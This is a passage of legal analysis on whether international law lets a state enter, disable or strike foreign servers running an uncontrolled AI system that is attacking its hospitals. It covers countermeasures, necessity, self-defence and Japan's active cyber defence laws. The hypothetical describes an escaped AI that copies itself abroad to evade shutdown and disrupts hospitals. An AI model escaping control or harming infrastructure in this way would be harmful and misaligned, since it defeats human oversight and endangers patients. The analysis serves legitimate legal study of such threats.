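Article 52 requires State A, before taking countermeasures, to call on State B to meet its obligations. State A must also announce its decision to take countermeasures and offer to negotiate. The Commission allows a state to send these messages close together or even at the same time, so the procedure doesn't have to take weeks.

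An injured state may take urgent countermeasures without giving notice if they are necessary to preserve its rights. The Commission had in mind a state that might empty its foreign bank accounts as soon as it heard that someone planned to freeze them. Similarly, if State A announces the time of its operation and the news leaks, an AI system that can copy itself may move to another country before the operation begins.

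Under Article 52, urgency excuses State A from giving notice and offering to negotiate, but not from first calling on State B to comply. The Czech Republic takes the same approach. Costa Rica would drop the procedural requirements whenever following them would defeat the purpose of the countermeasure. The United Kingdom has said it doesn't accept an obligation to give notice in every case.

The exception saves State A less time than it seems to, because State A usually has to send a warning anyway to establish the breach. But State A does not have to disclose when or how it will act.

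State A must not start countermeasures, and must suspend any it has started, if State B has ended its wrongful conduct and the dispute is before a court that can issue binding decisions. Because both conditions have to hold, State B can't protect a running AI system merely by filing a lawsuit.

### Force and other limits

Article 50 excludes countermeasures that breach the UN Charter's ban on force. The General Assembly had already declared in 1970 that states must refrain from reprisals involving force. State A therefore can't use a missile strike on the data centre as a countermeasure, or a remote operation that destroys enough equipment to count as force. A minority of the Tallinn experts would allow limited force in response to a use of force too small to be an armed attack. That wouldn't help State A, because State B has only failed to act and hasn't used force.

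Fundamental human rights also limit what State A may do. If it takes the whole data centre offline and a clinic in State B loses the records it needs to treat patients, State B's failure to suspend 40 accounts does not justify that harm. State A may not break into State B's embassy computers to look for passwords either, because diplomatic archives stay protected during a dispute. The harm must also be proportionate under Article 51, which matters most for the data centre's other customers.

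### Why harm to third states is not excused

A countermeasure is lawful only in relation to the state that committed the wrong. In 1915 a German submarine sank the *Cysne*, a steamer from Portugal, which was then neutral. Germany presented the sinking as part of its reprisals against Britain. An arbitral tribunal held in 1930 that Britain's conduct could not justify an act against Portugal. That case involved armed force, but the Commission applies the same principle to countermeasures.

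Not every loss abroad gives another government a claim, however. In the Commission's example, a state suspends a trade agreement as a countermeasure, and some companies lose business or go bankrupt. Third states can't complain about these side effects unless the measure breaches an obligation to them. If State A takes the data centre offline and a foreign online shop loses a day's sales, the shop's government probably has no claim. A foreign government whose tax system stops working has a much stronger claim, since interfering with inherently governmental functions can itself breach sovereignty.

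State B's failure also doesn't justify countermeasures against other states. If a copy of the AI system moves to a neighbouring country, State A can take countermeasures there only if that country has committed a breach of its own. State C's poor supervision of the developer, even if wrongful, would justify a response only against State C, such as suspending a trade concession, and not entry into servers in State B.

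A private company in State B owns the 40 servers, but this doesn't prevent State A from taking a countermeasure. State A would be setting aside its duty to respect State B's sovereignty, which it owes to State B no matter who owns the servers.

### Collective countermeasures

State A may lack the skills to do any of this. If its few specialists are busy restoring hospital networks, it might ask an ally, State D, to enter the 40 servers for it. Lawyers often call an uninjured state's action a collective countermeasure when it acts at the victim's request, and a third-party countermeasure when it acts in its own right because the obligation concerns all states. Delerue finds that governments and scholars often confuse the two.

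Estonia, which suffered a wave of cyberattacks in 2007, started the current debate. President Kersti Kaljulaid told a conference in Tallinn on 31 May 2019 that "states which are not directly injured may apply countermeasures" in support of the victim. The main argument for this position is that leaving each victim to respond alone is unfair to states without large cyber forces. Supporters also point out that allies may use force to help a state defend itself against an armed attack, so it seems odd to bar State D from deleting a file in another country on State A's behalf.

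Delerue counts ten other states that have since spoken on the issue, with differing views. That is a small group even among the states that have published positions on international law in cyberspace, which number 37 according to *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026).

Costa Rica takes one of the broadest views. It would let a third state act either at the injured state's request or in response to the breach of an obligation owed to all states. Ireland said in 2023 that practice permits third-party or collective countermeasures in limited circumstances, particularly after breaches of peremptory norms, and noted their value to states without the technology to respond alone. Poland argued in 2022 that customary law had developed enough to allow countermeasures in the general interest, mainly in response to breaches of peremptory norms.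 New Zealand is open to the view that an injured state may ask others for help in limited circumstances. Costa Rica's and New Zealand's positions help State A most, because Ireland and Poland focus on peremptory norms, and a failure to suspend 40 accounts is almost certainly not a breach of one.

France rejected collective countermeasures in 2019. Canada said in 2022 that it had not found enough state practice and opinio juris to conclude that they are lawful. Canada does accept that a state may give an injured state technical or legal assistance on request, as long as the injured state decides how to respond.

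The opponents' best authority is *Nicaragua*. The International Court of Justice said that Nicaragua's alleged misconduct could justify countermeasures only by its victims, named as El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica, and not by the United States. Supporters can reply that the United States had used force, so the Court didn't need to decide whether an ally may take peaceful measures. Opponents also worry about abuse. The Commission warned that countermeasures already favour powerful states, and collective ones could let a powerful state start a dispute by finding a willing victim.

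The ILC Articles leave open whether uninjured states may take countermeasures. Article 48 lets them demand that a wrongdoer stop, and claim reparation on the victim's behalf, if the obligation breached is owed to all states or protects the collective interest of a group to which they belong. Article 54 preserves their right to take "lawful measures", a phrase the Commission chose over "countermeasures" to avoid taking sides.

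The Commission looked at cases such as the American trade ban on Uganda in 1978 and the European flight ban on Yugoslavia in 1998, but judged the practice sparse and found no clearly recognised right to take such measures. Practice has grown since then, most visibly when Western governments froze Russia's central bank reserves in 2022. But those governments seldom called the freeze a countermeasure, and freezing reserves is quite different from breaking into servers.

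*Police Your Own* (Strasberg and Gherezghiher, 2025) proposes a version of the "unwilling or unable" test for collective countermeasures against states that don't police their own networks. Unwillingness fits a breach of due diligence, but inability is harder to reconcile with the law of countermeasures, because a state that has done all it can has committed no wrong.

*Enter Europe's Cyber Deterrence*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes a group of willing European states whose joint cyber operations could count as countermeasures. If only one member were injured, the others' participation would be open to dispute, because states disagree on whether uninjured states may take countermeasures. ComplexDiscovery reports that a recent paper identifies a common legal baseline among NATO's 32 members, including on countermeasures. That baseline can hardly include collective countermeasures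 while Estonia and Poland disagree with France and Canada about them.

State A can get much of the benefit without waiting for that dispute to end. State D could supply the software and explain how to use it, while State A's own operators enter the servers. If State A's countermeasure is lawful, helping with it should be lawful too. State D could also lend its specialists to State A. Under Article 6 of the ILC Articles, their conduct counts as State A's if they exercise its governmental authority and work under its exclusive direction, which rules out a team that still takes orders from its own headquarters.

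Allies can also apply pressure that needs no special justification. In CCDCOE's *Scenario 17*, a victim of cyber operations asks its allies for travel bans and public attribution as well as collective countermeasures. Refusing visas to State B's officials would normally be lawful, whether or not State D could lawfully enter the servers.

### Could an uncontrolled AI system breach an obligation owed to all states?

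The AI system itself could not breach an obligation owed to the international community as a whole, because these obligations bind states. State B might breach one by letting the system run, but only if the obligation already exists. The International Court of Justice has recognised a short list that includes the bans on aggression, genocide, slavery and racial discrimination, and respect for self-determination. The list does not include a duty to protect one foreign country's hospital networks from a rented server. In the hypothetical case, State B owes its duty to State A, and uninjured states have no claim of their own under Article 48.

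A system that endangered many countries at once would make a stronger case. The Commission expected the list to change over time. In its 2025 climate opinion, the Court found that states owe the international community as a whole a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate, because everyone depends on it. One could argue by analogy that states also owe the international community a duty to contain an AI system that was spreading through power grids and hospitals worldwide. No court has said so, and the analogy is weaker for a system that has attacked only one country.

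A treaty would be a firmer basis. The Biological Weapons Convention already requires its members to prevent the development of biological weapons on their territory. If State B knowingly let the AI system help someone make such a weapon, other members could probably claim that State B had breached a duty it owed to all of them. A treaty on dangerous AI could create a similar duty among its members. Even then, those states' only clear rights under Article 48 would be to demand that State B stop the system and to claim reparation. Whether they could also enter the servers would depend on the treaty's terms or on the unsettled law of third-party countermeasures.

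## Can a state plead necessity when the host state has done nothing wrong?

Unlike countermeasures, necessity doesn't depend on anyone having broken the law, so State A can plead it even if State B is not at fault. The situation of necessity can arise from a natural event such as a flood, or from a program that no state controls.

Because the plea lets a state harm another that has done nothing wrong, Article 25 of the ILC Articles sets strict conditions, all of which State A must meet. State A must be protecting an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, and its operation must be the only way to do so. The operation must not seriously impair an essential interest of State B, of any other state to which State A owes the obligation, or of the international community as a whole. State A must not have contributed substantially to the situation. A few obligations, such as some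 in humanitarian treaties, also exclude necessity, but the duty to respect sovereignty isn't one of them.

### The Torrey Canyon and the Danube dams

In March 1967 the Liberian oil tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground in international waters off Cornwall. After several attempts to contain the spill failed, the British government bombed the ship to burn the oil left on board. *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* (Schaller 2017) recounts that neither the owner nor any government protested. Britain offered no legal justification and said only that the danger was extreme and that it had tried everything else first.

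Lawyers often cite the *Torrey Canyon* incident as a case of necessity. It helps State A in one respect, because Liberia, the ship's flag state, had done nothing wrong either. But the ship was a leaking wreck outside any state's territory, and nobody had much reason to defend it, whereas the 40 servers are working machines inside State B.

The leading judgment is the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabcíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997). Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed by treaty in 1977 to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989, fearing damage to the environment and its drinking water. The Court confirmed that necessity is part of customary international law and accepted that Hungary had an essential interest at stake, but it rejected the plea. It found that the dangers were too uncertain in 1989 and that Hungary had other ways of dealing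 with them, even if they cost more. It also found that Hungary had helped to bring the situation about by asking to slow the project down, then asking to speed it up, and then abandoning it.

### The interest and the peril

In older cases, states tended to plead necessity when they thought their survival was at stake. In 1832 Portugal took property from British subjects to supply troops who were putting down unrest, although a treaty protected it. The British government's lawyers advised that Portugal could still do what was "absolutely and indispensably necessary" for its safety.

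The threshold for an essential interest is lower now. In *The Plea of Necessity*, Arimatsu and Schmitt (2021) count access to healthcare, power, food and clean water among every state's essential interests. A government can't make something essential merely by listing it as critical infrastructure, although the listing is evidence of its importance. Circumstances also matter, since a port may be essential to a country that imports its food by sea but not to one that imports it by road. State A's hospital networks qualify fairly easily, but one clinic's appointment system would not.

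The Tallinn experts consider a peril grave if it would destroy the interest or leave it "largely dysfunctional". A disruption that forces hospitals to turn away emergency patients would meet that test, but one that sends them back to paper records for an afternoon might not.

The Court in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* equated imminence with "immediacy" or "proximity" and said that a mere possibility falls far short of it. But it added that a distant peril can already be imminent if it is certain and inevitable. The International Law Commission accepts some uncertainty about the future, as long as the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril.

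In the hypothetical case, the AI system is already disrupting hospitals. The Tallinn experts apply the plea of necessity to harm that is under way as well as future harm, although the Commission wrote that in cases of necessity the peril "will not yet have occurred". If the plea covered only future harm, State A would lose its defence as soon as patients began to suffer.

The case is harder if the system has broken into the hospital networks but is lying dormant. The Tallinn experts would let State A act when its last window of opportunity to prevent the harm is about to close. With an AI system that can copy itself, State A could claim this on almost any evening, because the system might leave the 40 servers overnight. Schaller thinks this standard invites abuse, and he doubts that it reflects customary law on necessity. His objection is convincing here, because the Court's test is mainly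 about how certain the harm is, and the fact that State A may not get another chance to act doesn't show that the system will attack.

Schaller also discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Caroline Foster to relax the imminence requirement when the doubt is scientific, such as how a substance will react. She would relax it less when the harm depends on what a person decides to do. A dormant AI system doesn't fit easily into either category, because it is software but its developers may find its behavior as hard to predict as a stranger's. Schaller sees a similar problem with unidentified malicious code and warns that a looser test could seriously increase the risk of escalation.

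### The only way

State A is most likely to fail on the requirement that its operation be the only way. It can't plead necessity if it has a lawful alternative that would work, even an expensive or inconvenient one. It would have to consider blocking the traffic from the 40 servers, disconnecting the affected hospital machines and restoring records from backups. It would also have to ask the cloud company and State B to act, unless there was clearly no time. If State B answers and can suspend the accounts, State A's plea fails. Urgency alone is not enough, and Britain's plea of urgency for its minesweeping in the Corfu Channel was unsuccessful.

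Most of the Tallinn experts thought a state must accept a lawful offer of help from another country if it would solve the problem, such as an ally's offer to decrypt the hospitals' files. A minority thought the state need only consider its own capabilities. The majority followed the Commission's commentary, which also counts cooperation with other states among the alternatives, so State A should plan on the majority's stricter view.

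The same requirement limits the choice among the four actions. Arimatsu and Schmitt argue that if several measures are about equally likely to succeed, a state may use only the one that does the least harm to other states. State A may not delete the program if pausing it is enough, or ruin the firmware if deletion is enough. It could take the whole data centre offline only if its operators couldn't reach the 40 servers individually.

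The operation must also have a reasonable chance of working. Arimatsu and Schmitt don't require certainty, but they don't think a slim chance is enough, and they ask what a reasonable state would do in the same circumstances. State A could struggle to meet this requirement if it knows that copies of the system in other countries can take over the attack within minutes. Wiping the 40 servers would then do little for the hospitals, and it would be hard to describe the operation as the only way to protect them.

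### State B's essential interests

State A can't rely on necessity for an operation that seriously impairs one of State B's essential interests, even if State A's hospitals are in far greater danger than anything in State B. If it is unclear whether an impairment is serious, Arimatsu and Schmitt would resolve the doubt against the state that wants to act.

It makes more sense to judge whether an action impairs State B's essential interests by its practical consequences. State B could argue that sovereignty is itself an essential interest, but then any breach of sovereignty would rule out the plea, making it useless against a foreign server. Deleting an unauthorised program or disabling 40 rented servers would hardly impair State B's essential interests. Taking the data centre offline could, if State B's hospitals or tax authority were among the 300 customers.

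Schaller is not sure that this condition is customary law. In the older cases, governments didn't weigh their interests against those of the other state, and the American scholar Robert Sloane traces the idea to domestic criminal law. State A shouldn't rely on that doubt, because France, the Netherlands and the Czech Republic all include some version of the condition in their positions on cyber operations.

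### Contribution to the situation

A state loses the plea only if its contribution to the emergency was, in the Commission's words, "sufficiently substantial and not merely incidental or peripheral". The Tallinn experts didn't think a state's failure to protect its own networks was enough. State A could therefore still plead necessity even if its hospitals had put off software updates for years.

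It is hard to predict how a court would judge whether a state contributed to its own emergency. After Argentina's financial crisis of 2001, foreign investors sued it for breaking its commitments to them, and Argentina pleaded necessity. The tribunal in *CMS* (2005) found that Argentina's own policies had contributed substantially to the crisis. The tribunal in *LG&E* (2006) found no serious evidence that they had contributed to it.

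### What governments have said

CCDCOE's *Plea of necessity* collects the positions of eight states. Norway's is the most useful to State A. If someone uses infrastructure in a third country for an internationally wrongful cyber operation, Norway says the injured state may, under certain conditions, destroy or disrupt that operation, "even if this violates the territorial sovereignty of the third State". Norway's position doesn't require the third country to have done anything wrong.

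Norway's example doesn't quite match the hypothetical case, because an internationally wrongful operation is attributable to a state and the AI system's actions aren't. But Norway's general definition covers any grave and imminent peril, "whether cyber in nature or not". It would be odd for Norway to allow action against a foreign intelligence service's program but forbid it against an identical program that had escaped from a company.

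Germany says a state may sometimes use "active counter-operations" even when it can't rely on countermeasures or self-defence. It considers protecting citizens from serious physical harm an essential interest of every state, whether or not the attack hits critical infrastructure. In its view, the more important an interest is to the basic functioning of the state, the less grave the peril has to be. Germany would also let a state act before it has clearly established where an operation came from, though it should keep trying to find out.

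The Netherlands agrees that a state need not know the precise origin of the damage or whether another state is responsible. Its examples of essential interests are the electricity grid, the water supply and the banking system. Sufficient harm could be severe shocks to the financial markets or the loss of almost the entire internet, but an "impediment or inconvenience" isn't enough. Disruption across a national hospital system would probably meet the Dutch standard, but slow computers at a few hospitals would not.

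The Czech Republic is less specific about the harm. Like Germany, it doesn't expect the state to have assessed the total damage first, and it accepts that the damage need not be physical. But it is more careful about proof, requiring the evidence reasonably available at the time to clearly establish the peril. Sweden mainly repeats the Commission's warning that necessity will "only rarely" excuse a breach. Japan simply refers to the conditions in Article 25, and Switzerland also speaks in general terms. France doesn't rule out the plea but says its own measures would remain peaceful.

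None of the eight governments mentions an operation it has justified in this way. In 2017, Schaller also knew of no state practice on necessity in cyberspace. The statements are therefore good evidence of what these governments believe the law permits, but weak evidence that states in general agree.

### A gap-filler or a pretext

Arimatsu and Schmitt call necessity an overlooked option for states that can't use self-defence or countermeasures. Attackers are often private groups, and victims often can't prove that a state is behind them. Sometimes the victim knows which state is responsible but can't say which rule it broke, as when an operation repeatedly interrupts the power supply without damaging anything. A state can plead necessity in all these situations. It can also act before the harm begins, which the law of countermeasures doesn't allow.

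Schaller worries about the same flexibility. A state that pleads necessity decides for itself that the danger is grave and that nothing else will work, then interferes with computers in a country that may have had no part in the attack. He expects that frequent use of the plea would make governments more likely to misread each other and conflicts more likely to escalate. He also notes that Rule 26 of the Tallinn Manual, on necessity, says that a state "may act", while Article 25 says that a state may not invoke necessity unless it meets the conditions. The Manual leaves two of those conditions, on the state's own contribution to the danger and on the impairment of other states' interests, to its commentary.

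The two sides agree on most of the law. Arimatsu and Schmitt also say the conditions are strict and suitable cases are rare. They rely heavily on the Tallinn Manual, but Schmitt directed it, so its agreement with them is not independent support. Schaller's concern seems especially relevant to AI, because a government that wanted to damage a rival's data centre could easily call a system there dangerous, and outsiders would struggle to check the claim.

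Schaller proposes that states agree on procedures for cyber emergencies. He thinks a starting point could be the duties in a 1969 convention on dealing with oil pollution from accidents on the high seas, which states adopted after the *Torrey Canyon* disaster. The convention requires a coastal state to keep its measures proportionate, consult the other states affected and report what it has done. It also has rules on compensation and disputes. Because a binding treaty would take a long time, Schaller suggests beginning with a political code of conduct.

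Lahmann takes a similar view in his 2020 book *Unilateral Remedies to Cyber Operations*. He sees necessity as the obvious alternative when a victim can't attribute an attack in time, but he finds the customary rule too flawed to rely on and outlines a special emergency regime for cyberspace. Such a regime would suit State A because it would settle in advance whom to call and what evidence to hand over, but states like State B would have to agree to it.

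It is also unclear whether an ally, State D, could act for State A. Arimatsu and Schmitt think the answer may depend on whether necessity is a justification, which makes the act lawful, or an excuse, which leaves the act unlawful but relieves the endangered state of responsibility. If it is a justification, State D could enter the servers at State A's request. If it is an excuse, State D might be responsible for violating State B's sovereignty even though State A would not be. The Commission's commentary doesn't settle the point.

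### Japan's active cyber defence laws

Japan has gone further than most states in turning these arguments into legislation. Its 2022 National Security Strategy called for "active cyber defence", meaning the government would stop serious attacks at their source. An expert panel reported in November 2024 on how to do this. It considered whether entering a server abroad could violate the other country's sovereignty and, if so, what could justify it. The panel thought necessity would be easier to invoke in practice than countermeasures. That makes sense, because Japan would often have to act before it could prove that a foreign state was behind an attack.

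Japan's parliament passed the laws in May 2025. One is a new act on cyber response capabilities, and the other amends existing laws, including those on the police and the Self-Defense Forces, the country's military. The amended police law lets specially designated officers enter a computer being used for an attack and neutralise the threat, if serious harm to people's lives, bodies or property is otherwise likely. The prime minister can order the Self-Defense Forces to join the police against highly organised attacks with a foreign government behind them.

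The police don't need a court warrant. In a blog post on the laws, the Japanese programmer Jxck (2026) compares this power to an officer's power to enter a house without permission after hearing screams. An independent committee must approve each operation beforehand, or be notified afterwards if the operation is too urgent to wait. According to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan launches active cyberdefense program* (2026), the government set up this committee in April 2026. If the server appears to be abroad, the authorities must first consult the foreign minister. This gives the ministry responsible for international law a chance to object, although the law doesn't require anyone to contact the host state.

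While parliament was debating the laws, Japan's government said it didn't expect the operations to destroy the target servers or stop them from working. Deleting an AI system's files would be consistent with this assurance, but disabling the servers would not. The assurance also helps Japan under international law, because an operation that leaves the server working is less likely to impair another state's essential interests and, on some views, may not breach its sovereignty.

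The power to enter and neutralise servers took effect on 1 October 2026, along with new reporting duties for critical infrastructure operators. The government's power to collect and analyse communications data follows on 23 November 2027, according to Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026). Until then, the police can act against a hostile server but lack one of the main tools that the laws provide for finding it. A senior government figure told TV Asahi (2026) that the new powers were the cyber equivalent of the ability to strike enemy bases, which is hard to reconcile with the modest operations that the government had described to parliament.

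The first public request came within weeks, on 24 October, when the internet company GMO asked the Japanese government to trace, block and neutralise the infrastructure of hackers who had broken into servers it rents to currency traders (Stan, 2026, *GMO asks Japan for active cyber defence after hack*). The breach may have affected up to 26,739 servers, and the hackers were threatening to place unauthorised orders through accounts at more than 70 brokers. GMO said this would be the first use of the powers. Jxck objects that companies can't order such an operation, just as a burglary victim can't order a house search.

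It is not publicly known whether Japan has disabled any foreign server since then, and Jxck expects the authorities not to announce individual operations. The government is preparing for more of them. ABC News' *Japan announces emergency cybersecurity package following a wave of attacks* (2026) reports that a 10 billion yen ($63 million) package announced on 6 November will improve the government's ability to access hackers' servers.

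The GMO case also shows a gap between Japanese and international law. Serious harm to property can be enough under the police law, but Article 25 requires a threat to an essential interest of the state. Fraudulent trades in private accounts would probably not qualify, even if the losses were large, unless they threatened the financial system. A police operation could therefore be lawful in Japan but still be an unjustified breach of another country's sovereignty. An attack on Japanese hospitals would meet both tests much more easily.

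### Can necessity excuse force?

The Tallinn experts disagreed on whether a state may plead necessity for a use of force. Those who thought it may not said, as Corn and Jensen do, that force needs its own exception to the UN Charter's ban. They also thought force always harms an essential interest of the state it hits, so it could never meet the plea's conditions.

The others replied that a victim might otherwise have no remedy. If the attack is too small to be an armed attack and no state is responsible for it, self-defence and countermeasures are both unavailable. They also noted that an operation can count as force without destroying anything or hurting anyone, for instance by permanently stopping a system from working.

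Schaller rejects necessity as a justification for force because he considers the whole ban on force a peremptory norm, and necessity can't excuse a departure from such a norm. Arimatsu and Schmitt call this a mistake, since states may use force in self-defence or with consent, and in their view only the ban on aggression is peremptory. Schaller's conclusion may hold even if they are right, because the Commission wrote that Article 25 isn't meant to cover conduct that the primary rules already regulate, and it mentioned the use of force in particular. It would also be strange if the Charter allowed force only against an armed attack while an unwritten plea allowed it against a state that had done nothing wrong.

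State A therefore shouldn't expect necessity to excuse a missile strike on the data centre, or a remote operation destructive enough to count as force. The *Torrey Canyon* bombing doesn't help State A, because the Royal Navy and Air Force bombed a wreck in international waters, not another state's territory. The minority of lawyers who would allow some force are thinking of something closer to ruining the firmware of the 40 servers, and State A could usually delete the files instead.

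### Compensation

Necessity suspends an obligation only while the peril lasts. Under Article 27, State A must respect State B's sovereignty again once its own hospitals are safe, so its operators have to log out and remove any backdoor they installed.

The article leaves open whether a state that pleads necessity must pay for material loss. The Commission expected the states involved to agree on whether compensation was due and how much. Hungary told the Court in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* that necessity wouldn't release it from compensating its partner. In the Argentine cases, the *CMS* tribunal thought that compensation would be due even if the plea succeeded, while the *LG&E* tribunal left investors to bear their losses for the period of necessity. Under the 1969 oil pollution convention, a state that breaks the convention's rules pays only for damage beyond what was reasonably necessary.

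State A has a weak case for refusing to pay. State B and the data centre's owner did nothing wrong, and they bore a cost so that State A's hospitals could keep working. Fair compensation would cover the technicians' hours, any replacement parts and the cost of checking the rest of the building for traces of the operation. It wouldn't have to cover the deleted copy of the AI system, which nobody was entitled to run there. Offering to pay doesn't make a plea succeed if it fails on other grounds, but it would make State B less likely to dispute a borderline one.

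### If State A is also the developer's state

Suppose the company that built the AI system is based in State A, not State C. The threat to the hospitals and the effect on State B are the same, but State B can now argue that State A contributed to the situation.

The company's mistakes are not State A's own conduct, but a state can also contribute by failing to act, as Hungary's case shows. If thieves stole the system from a company that State A had supervised properly, its contribution was probably peripheral. If State A's regulator knew that the company was testing the system without basic safeguards and let it continue, State B would have a strong objection. If State A's own military had commissioned the system and waived the safety tests, the plea would almost certainly fail.

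State A might answer that the Tallinn experts forgive a state for protecting its own networks badly. That comparison isn't very good, because a hospital with weak passwords mostly endangers itself, while a developer with weak security can endanger people in any country its system reaches.

Showing that entering the servers was the only way also becomes harder, because State A can order the company to explain how the system works and how to stop it, then pass those instructions to State B's technicians. State A can't avoid the problem by ordering the company to send a shutdown command to the 40 servers, because the command would still count as State A's own act.

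This can be harsh on the patients, who had no part in building the system. If State A has lost the plea through its own carelessness, it cannot enter the servers on grounds of necessity, even while the hospitals are failing. It would have to ask State B for permission, and State B would probably ask how the system escaped.

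## Can a state use force in self-defence against an AI system that no state controls?

If State A's operators can't get into the 40 servers, State B refuses to switch them off, and patients in State A are dying, State A might consider a physical strike. Countermeasures could not justify a strike, and necessity very probably could not either. Unless the Security Council authorised it, State A would therefore have to rely on self-defence under Article 51. Even if the harm is grave enough to be an armed attack, no state has attacked State A, and State A would be bombing a country that has only failed to act.

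### Armed attacks by non-state actors

Article 51 preserves self-defence "if an armed attack occurs against a Member of the United Nations". The victim has to be a state, but the text doesn't specify who the attacker must be. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice read it narrowly. An armed group's violence could be an armed attack if a state had sent the group or was substantially involved in what it did.

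State practice changed after 11 September 2001. The next day, the Security Council adopted Resolution 1368, which recognised the right of self-defence in response to al-Qaeda's attacks on the United States. The Council repeated this in Resolution 1373 later that month. NATO invoked the mutual defence clause in its treaty for the first time, and the Organization of American States took a similar decision. On 7 October, the United States and the United Kingdom wrote to the Council that they were acting in self-defence against al-Qaeda. Canada, France, Australia, Germany and others sent similar letters over the following months.

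*The Virginia-Georgetown Manual Concerning the Use of Force Under International Law* (Graham, 2024) cites this practice as support for the rule that states may defend themselves against non-state actors who attack from abroad. The manual is a restatement by experts from ten countries, eight of them in NATO, so it is better evidence of Western opinion than of a worldwide consensus. The 2001 precedent is also less clear than it looks, because the Taliban, who controlled most of Afghanistan, were sheltering al-Qaeda.

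The International Court of Justice didn't follow this practice. In its 2004 advisory opinion on the wall Israel was building in occupied Palestinian territory, it described self-defence as a response to an armed attack "by one State against another State". Judges Higgins, Kooijmans and Buergenthal objected that Article 51 contains no such condition. The Court also noted that Israel controlled the territory from which the threat came, so the Court may not have meant to set a general rule.

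In *Armed Activities* (2005), the International Court of Justice rejected Uganda's claim of self-defence against rebels based in the Congo because their attacks were not attributable to the Congolese state. But it expressly left open whether a state may defend itself against large-scale attacks by irregular forces. Schmitt and Watts think the Court ignored recent history. Most of the Tallinn Manual experts, though not all, also thought that non-state actors can carry out armed attacks.

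Governments are similarly divided over cyber operations. Schmitt and Pakkam list the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Denmark, Italy and Poland among those that accept self-defence against non-state actors. Brazil and the African Union reject it. France also rejects it in principle, but it used force against the Islamic State group (ISIL) in Syria on the ground that the group was a "quasi-State", and it concedes that general practice may shift.

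The supporters have the better argument from the text, and most state practice supports their view. But they may well be outnumbered, since their opponents include the African Union's members. If State A's claim depends on this point, State A should expect many governments to reject the claim, however strong the evidence.

### Can a program carry out an armed attack?

All this practice concerns people. Graham's manual defines a non-state actor as "a person or group of persons", which excludes an AI system running on its own. State A could argue for a wider definition, look for people behind the system, or accept that nobody has attacked it.

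The argument for treating the AI system as a non-state actor starts with Article 51, whose text doesn't require the attacker to be human. The effects on the hospitals are also the same whether a person or a program chose them. According to International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026), the scale and effects test for an armed attack doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. If so, harm that nobody intended could still amount to an armed attack.

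But the Court has sometimes considered intention. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), a dispute between Iran and the United States, it found no armed attack on the United States, partly because nobody had proved that a mine which struck an American-flagged tanker was laid with the specific intention of harming American ships. Such a test makes little sense for a program, unless one treats the program's goal as an intention.

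Security writers describe AI systems that no state controls as actors. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) calls an uncontrolled AI a "novel, non-human threat actor", mainly because the threat of retaliation is unlikely to deter it. Antunes's *Artificial intelligence as a new actor of international security?* raises the same possibility as a question of international law. Calling an AI system an actor is useful for planning a defence but doesn't give it that status in law.

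State A can more easily justify force in self-defence if people released the system to attack State A's hospitals. Those people are then the non-state actor and the AI system is their weapon, much as a bomb with a timer is still a weapon after the bomber has left. This is true even if they didn't choose each hospital. The reasoning fails if the system copied itself out of a company's laboratory, because the company may have been careless but it didn't attack anyone. Someone who steals the system and releases it to see what happens is an intermediate case.

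The person who launched a system isn't always the one who caused the attack. Buchan gives the example of an outsider who puts specially designed stickers on a civilian building, so that a state's AI weapon mistakes the building for a military target and strikes it. In State A's case, someone could similarly have directed the stolen system at the hospitals by feeding it false information, without possessing it.

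State A may also be unable to find out who released the system. O'Meara (2025) argues in *Exploring the Necessity and Proportionality of Self-Defense in the Cyber Context* that a state may not use force against a cyberattack until it has positively identified the state or non-state actor responsible. On that view, State A couldn't strike the 40 servers even if it was certain that the attack came from them. This seems too strict for a system that is acting alone. The main reason for identifying the attacker is to avoid hitting someone who wasn't involved, and finding out who released the system wouldn't make its location any more certain. But State A could hardly claim self-defence against a group of people if it had no evidence that such a group exists.

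If there is no human attacker, the AI system resembles a forest fire about to cross a border. A fire can kill more people than a terrorist group, but nobody claims a right of self-defence against it. The threatened state can ask permission to send firefighters, or send them without it and plead necessity. State A could plead necessity for deleting the AI system's files, but very probably not for a missile strike.

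Unlike a fire, an AI system can select hospitals as targets, evade defences and copy itself to another country when someone fights it. These abilities make it more dangerous, but they don't make it an attacker. A virus also spreads and adapts to treatment, yet a state may not bomb a foreign city to stop an epidemic.

The comparison with a natural hazard therefore fits existing law best when no person is directing the system. It is also safer, because a government that could call any malfunctioning program an attacker would have an easy pretext for bombing a rival's data centre. States could still change the law through their practice, as many tried to do after 2001. A government whose patients were dying would probably call the system a non-state actor, and whether the law changed would depend largely on whether other governments accepted that claim.

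### The unwilling or unable doctrine

Even if State A has suffered an armed attack, it must still justify using force in State B. Some governments rely on the "unwilling or unable" doctrine. Deeks, in *Who Is on Board with "Unwilling or Unable"?*, describes it as the view that force against a non-state actor in another country may be lawful without that country's consent. The non-state actor must have carried out an armed attack, and the host state must be unwilling or unable to deal with the threat.

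The "unwilling or unable" doctrine goes back to the law of neutrality. A neutral country must stop warring states from using its territory as a base. If it won't or can't stop one side, the other may act against the enemy forces there. Terranova's *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies* (2023), a student article in a Georgetown University law journal, points out that this law applies only to wars between states. It therefore supports the modern doctrine only by analogy, and the analogy is even weaker for software that isn't fighting for anyone.

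Terranova gives the *Caroline* incident of 1837, when British forces entered the United States to attack Canadian rebels and their American supporters, as an early example involving a non-state group. The British envoy, Lord Ashburton, later accused the United States of being unwilling to act, complaining that an American militia regiment stationed nearby had "looked on without any attempt at interference". In 1996, Turkey defended operations against Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq on the ground that Iraq was unable to act because it had lost control of the area.

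The fullest recent debate concerned Syria. In September 2014 the United States informed the UN that it was striking ISIL there to protect Iraq, which had asked for help. It said that Syria "cannot and will not" deal effectively with the group's safe havens. Canada, Turkey and Australia made similar arguments in letters to the Security Council in 2015. Belgium's narrower argument, made in 2016, relied on the Syrian government's loss of effective control over the territory that ISIL occupied. That argument does little to help State A, because State B's government firmly controls the town where the data centre stands.

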